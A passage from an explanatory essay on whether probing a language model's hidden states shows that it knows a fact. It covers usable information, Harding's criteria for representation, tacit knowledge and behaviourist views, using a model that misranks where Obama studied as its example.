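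The paper's own measurements show the limits of the argument. In theory, BERT's hidden states hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context, but the estimate for multilingual BERT was higher in only five of 11 languages. In Turkish it was lower, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags, because the probes had too little data to extract all the information. The paper concludes that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but it does not define ease of extraction.

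### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | nothing) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the right label *y* after seeing *x*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain texts carry the same Shannon information about the message's topic. But a reader who cannot decrypt the message learns almost nothing from the encrypted text, so decrypting it creates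 usable information.

Suppose a hidden state contains a random key *a* and an encrypted answer *b*. If the key is 0, *b* is the answer, and if the key is 1, *b* is the opposite of the answer.

| Key *a* | Encrypted answer *b* | Answer *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally likely, *a* and *b* together determine *y*, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. But the best a linear classifier can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, because any weight on *b* that helps when the key is 0 hurts equally when the key is 1. The uncertainty about *y* is still 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the next layer computes *c* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which equals *y* in every row, a linear classifier can use the full bit.

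Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, because the computation adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Either way, the first premise is no longer trivial, because a linear probe can now fail to find an answer that the input determines.

However, the second premise still fails when we count only usable information. A linear classifier with a separate input for each name can store every person's university in its weights, so with enough examples, the names alone provide all the usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) addresses this by limiting the data. It measures how much the hidden states help a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task and has seen only a certain number of examples. Examples about other people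 help such a learner connect Obama with Harvard if the model gives Harvard graduates similar hidden states, but not if the learner sees only an arbitrary label for each person. With unlimited data, the hidden states' advantage over names can disappear, and the original objection applies again.

A test of the second premise should therefore use people who are missing from the probe's training data, and subtract what a probe could infer from the input alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) does this subtraction by comparing a probe given only a baseline with one given both the baseline and the hidden states. For Obama, the baseline could be the spelling of his name, because spelling can hint at the answer. A Korean name, for instance, may suggest a Korean university. The model's token vectors would be too strict a baseline, because they are part of the model's weights and may store part of the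 fact. Measuring selectivity and probing networks with random weights provide further checks.

Immer and colleagues compare types of probe instead of choosing one in advance. They score each combination of hidden states and probe by how probable it makes the correct labels, averaged over the weights the probe might have had before training. Probes that are too simple or too flexible get lower scores, and for BERT a nonlinear probe sometimes scores highest. But the highest-scoring probe may work quite differently from anything inside the model.

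### Whether the model can read it too

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key and can decrypt it. A probe learns from labelled examples how to decode information in the model's activations, but the model itself may have no equivalent way to decode it. The information may also be somewhere the relevant later layers cannot access.

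Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, replies that probes can stand in for the ways later layers might read a hidden state, if researchers accept only plausible probes. Harding suggests that a plausible probe should be accurate, linear and no larger than necessary, but treats these conditions as provisional. Linearity is a reasonable requirement for language models because each layer begins by rescaling the hidden states and multiplying them by weight matrices, so the next layer could learn to extract what a linear probe reads.

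But Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking task requires the model to compare universities as well as extract them. Let *a* now be the university that the model has stored for a person (0 for Stanford, 1 for Harvard) and *b* the university named in the sentence. The sentence is false when *a* and *b* differ, the same pattern as in the cipher. Even if linear probes could read both universities perfectly, a linear output layer that received only these two numbers could not tell true sentences from false ones, so an earlier layer has to make the comparison.

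A better probe for this task would therefore use the hidden state that the output layer receives to predict whether the sentence agrees with the stored fact. If a linear probe succeeds there, the model's output layer could also succeed with different weights. Baker and colleagues write that reusing a model for a new task requires only that it contain the right information in a usable format. The utilization gap suggests this is too optimistic, unless "usable" includes the comparison the new task needs.

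### When information becomes representation

The objection to the fourth premise is that storing information is not the same as knowing it. A phone book contains thousands of readable numbers but doesn't know them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from the philosophical literature that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system is set up to use it. If no part of a model uses a direction in its hidden states as information about a university, "Harvard" may be only the researcher's name for that direction.

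Harding proposes three criteria for saying that hidden states represent a property:

- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the hidden states could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A successful probe establishes only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Harding would remove the information, as in amnesic probing, but under stricter conditions. After the removal, no plausible probe should be able to recover the information, other properties should be almost unchanged, and the output should get worse in the expected way. For example, a model may give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both close to 50%. If the model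 switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

A researcher can test for misrepresentation by moving the hidden state towards the correct value and checking whether the output improves. Harding's example is a finetuned BERT that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If BERT rejects the sentence because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the hidden state to represent a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

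Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a model could represent Obama's university for completing sentences but not for ranking them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general theory should avoid this relativity, and also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. The relativity lets us describe the utilization gap without contradiction. However, it gives no single answer to whether the model knows the fact, and the criteria apply to parts of a model, not to what the model as a whole knows.

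### Competence and performance

The best defence of the fourth premise is that people also fail to use things they know. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in practice. Someone can lose track of a long sentence because of distraction or limited memory and still know the grammar. Similarly, a finetuned model might know where Obama studied but fail because its new output layer uses the wrong feature.

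Any failure can be explained away by claiming that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Anyone who makes this claim should therefore identify the obstacle and predict that removing it will restore the right answer. The repair must not supply the missing fact. If the model gets a fact about Obama wrong, for example, a fair test would train a new output layer only on other people, because training it on Obama could teach it the answer.

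### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

Chomsky held that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they cannot state. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, and asked how anyone could tell which set guides it. Budding (2025) answers this question for language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge.

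Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit rules in a database and behaviour that happens to fit a rule. A system has tacit knowledge of a fact if a single internal cause produces its answers to all the inputs that concern that fact. One network might use the same mechanism for every prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, while another has memorised the answer to each prompt separately. Their answers could be identical, but changing the shared mechanism would change all of the first network's answers, while changing one memorised connection in the second would affect only one prompt.

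Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions, because similar inputs do not share an identical internal feature. Budding argues that language models only need to give such inputs similar vectors. Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that some models meet the main condition. In that experiment, editing one fact in GPT-J usually changed the model's answers to paraphrases and mostly left other facts alone. A later study found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reliably locate where a model stores a fact.

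Paraphrases are also a fairly easy test, because the model still completes a sentence each time. They don't show that the same internal cause produces the model's answers in a ranking task. Elhelo and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it does, because nearly half of the testable cases contradicted the idea of a single store of facts.

Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. One argument that it doesn't is that people can use their beliefs in many different situations, while tacit knowledge often works only in specific ones. A model's knowledge of a fact fits that description of tacit knowledge well if the model can complete a sentence stating the fact but can't apply it.

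### Knowledge as reliable behaviour

A behaviourist would say that knowledge is what a system can reliably do. On this view, a sentence the model completes is evidence of knowledge, but an activation probe's answer is not, because the probe produces it rather than the model. Calderon and colleagues' definition of a known fact is close to this view because it requires right answers to four different questions. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge as ranking departs from it by also allowing scores from hidden states.

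Budding objects that behaviour can fit several rules at once. A classifier that separates cats from dogs might use their ears or their pupils. A behaviourist can reply that testing the classifier on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule it uses, without examining the network's internals. But such tests do not show where in the network the rule is, or what an intervention would change. Behaviourists also have to specify how many tasks a system must handle before its behaviour counts as reliable.

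### One failure, five verdicts

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama graduated from" with "Harvard", but after finetuning on other facts, it ranks the sentence ending in "Stanford" first. The table applies each view to this case.

| View | Verdict on the model | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | It had the fact in a usable form before finetuning, but may have lost it since | A probe trained on other people finds "Harvard" in the finetuned model |
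| Harding's criteria | It represented the university for completing the sentence, but there is no evidence that it does for ranking | Moving the hidden state towards "Harvard" makes the model choose the right sentence, so the state had misrepresented the university |
| Tacit knowledge | It may have tacit knowledge that serves completions only | Editing the stored university changes the completion and the ranking together |
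| Competence and performance | It may know the fact but fail to apply it | The model still chooses Stanford after researchers remove every obstacle they can identify |
| Reliable behaviour | It could complete one sentence, which is not enough to count as knowing the fact | The finetuned model answers correctly in many other wordings and tasks |

For the test of tacit knowledge, researchers could reattach the original output layer to the finetuned model, so that it can complete sentences again.

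The views would still conflict on some results. Suppose a probe finds "Harvard" in the finetuned model, but removing that information does not affect the ranking. The information is then available. A defender of hidden competence could still say that the model knows the fact if a new output layer, trained on examples about other people, ranks the Harvard sentence first. By Harding's criteria, the original finetuned model does not represent the university for this task, and a behaviourist would judge it by its wrong answer. A developer deciding whether to retrain the output layer or teach the fact again needs to know whether the information is available, while someone who relies on the model's rankings needs to know whether the model uses it.
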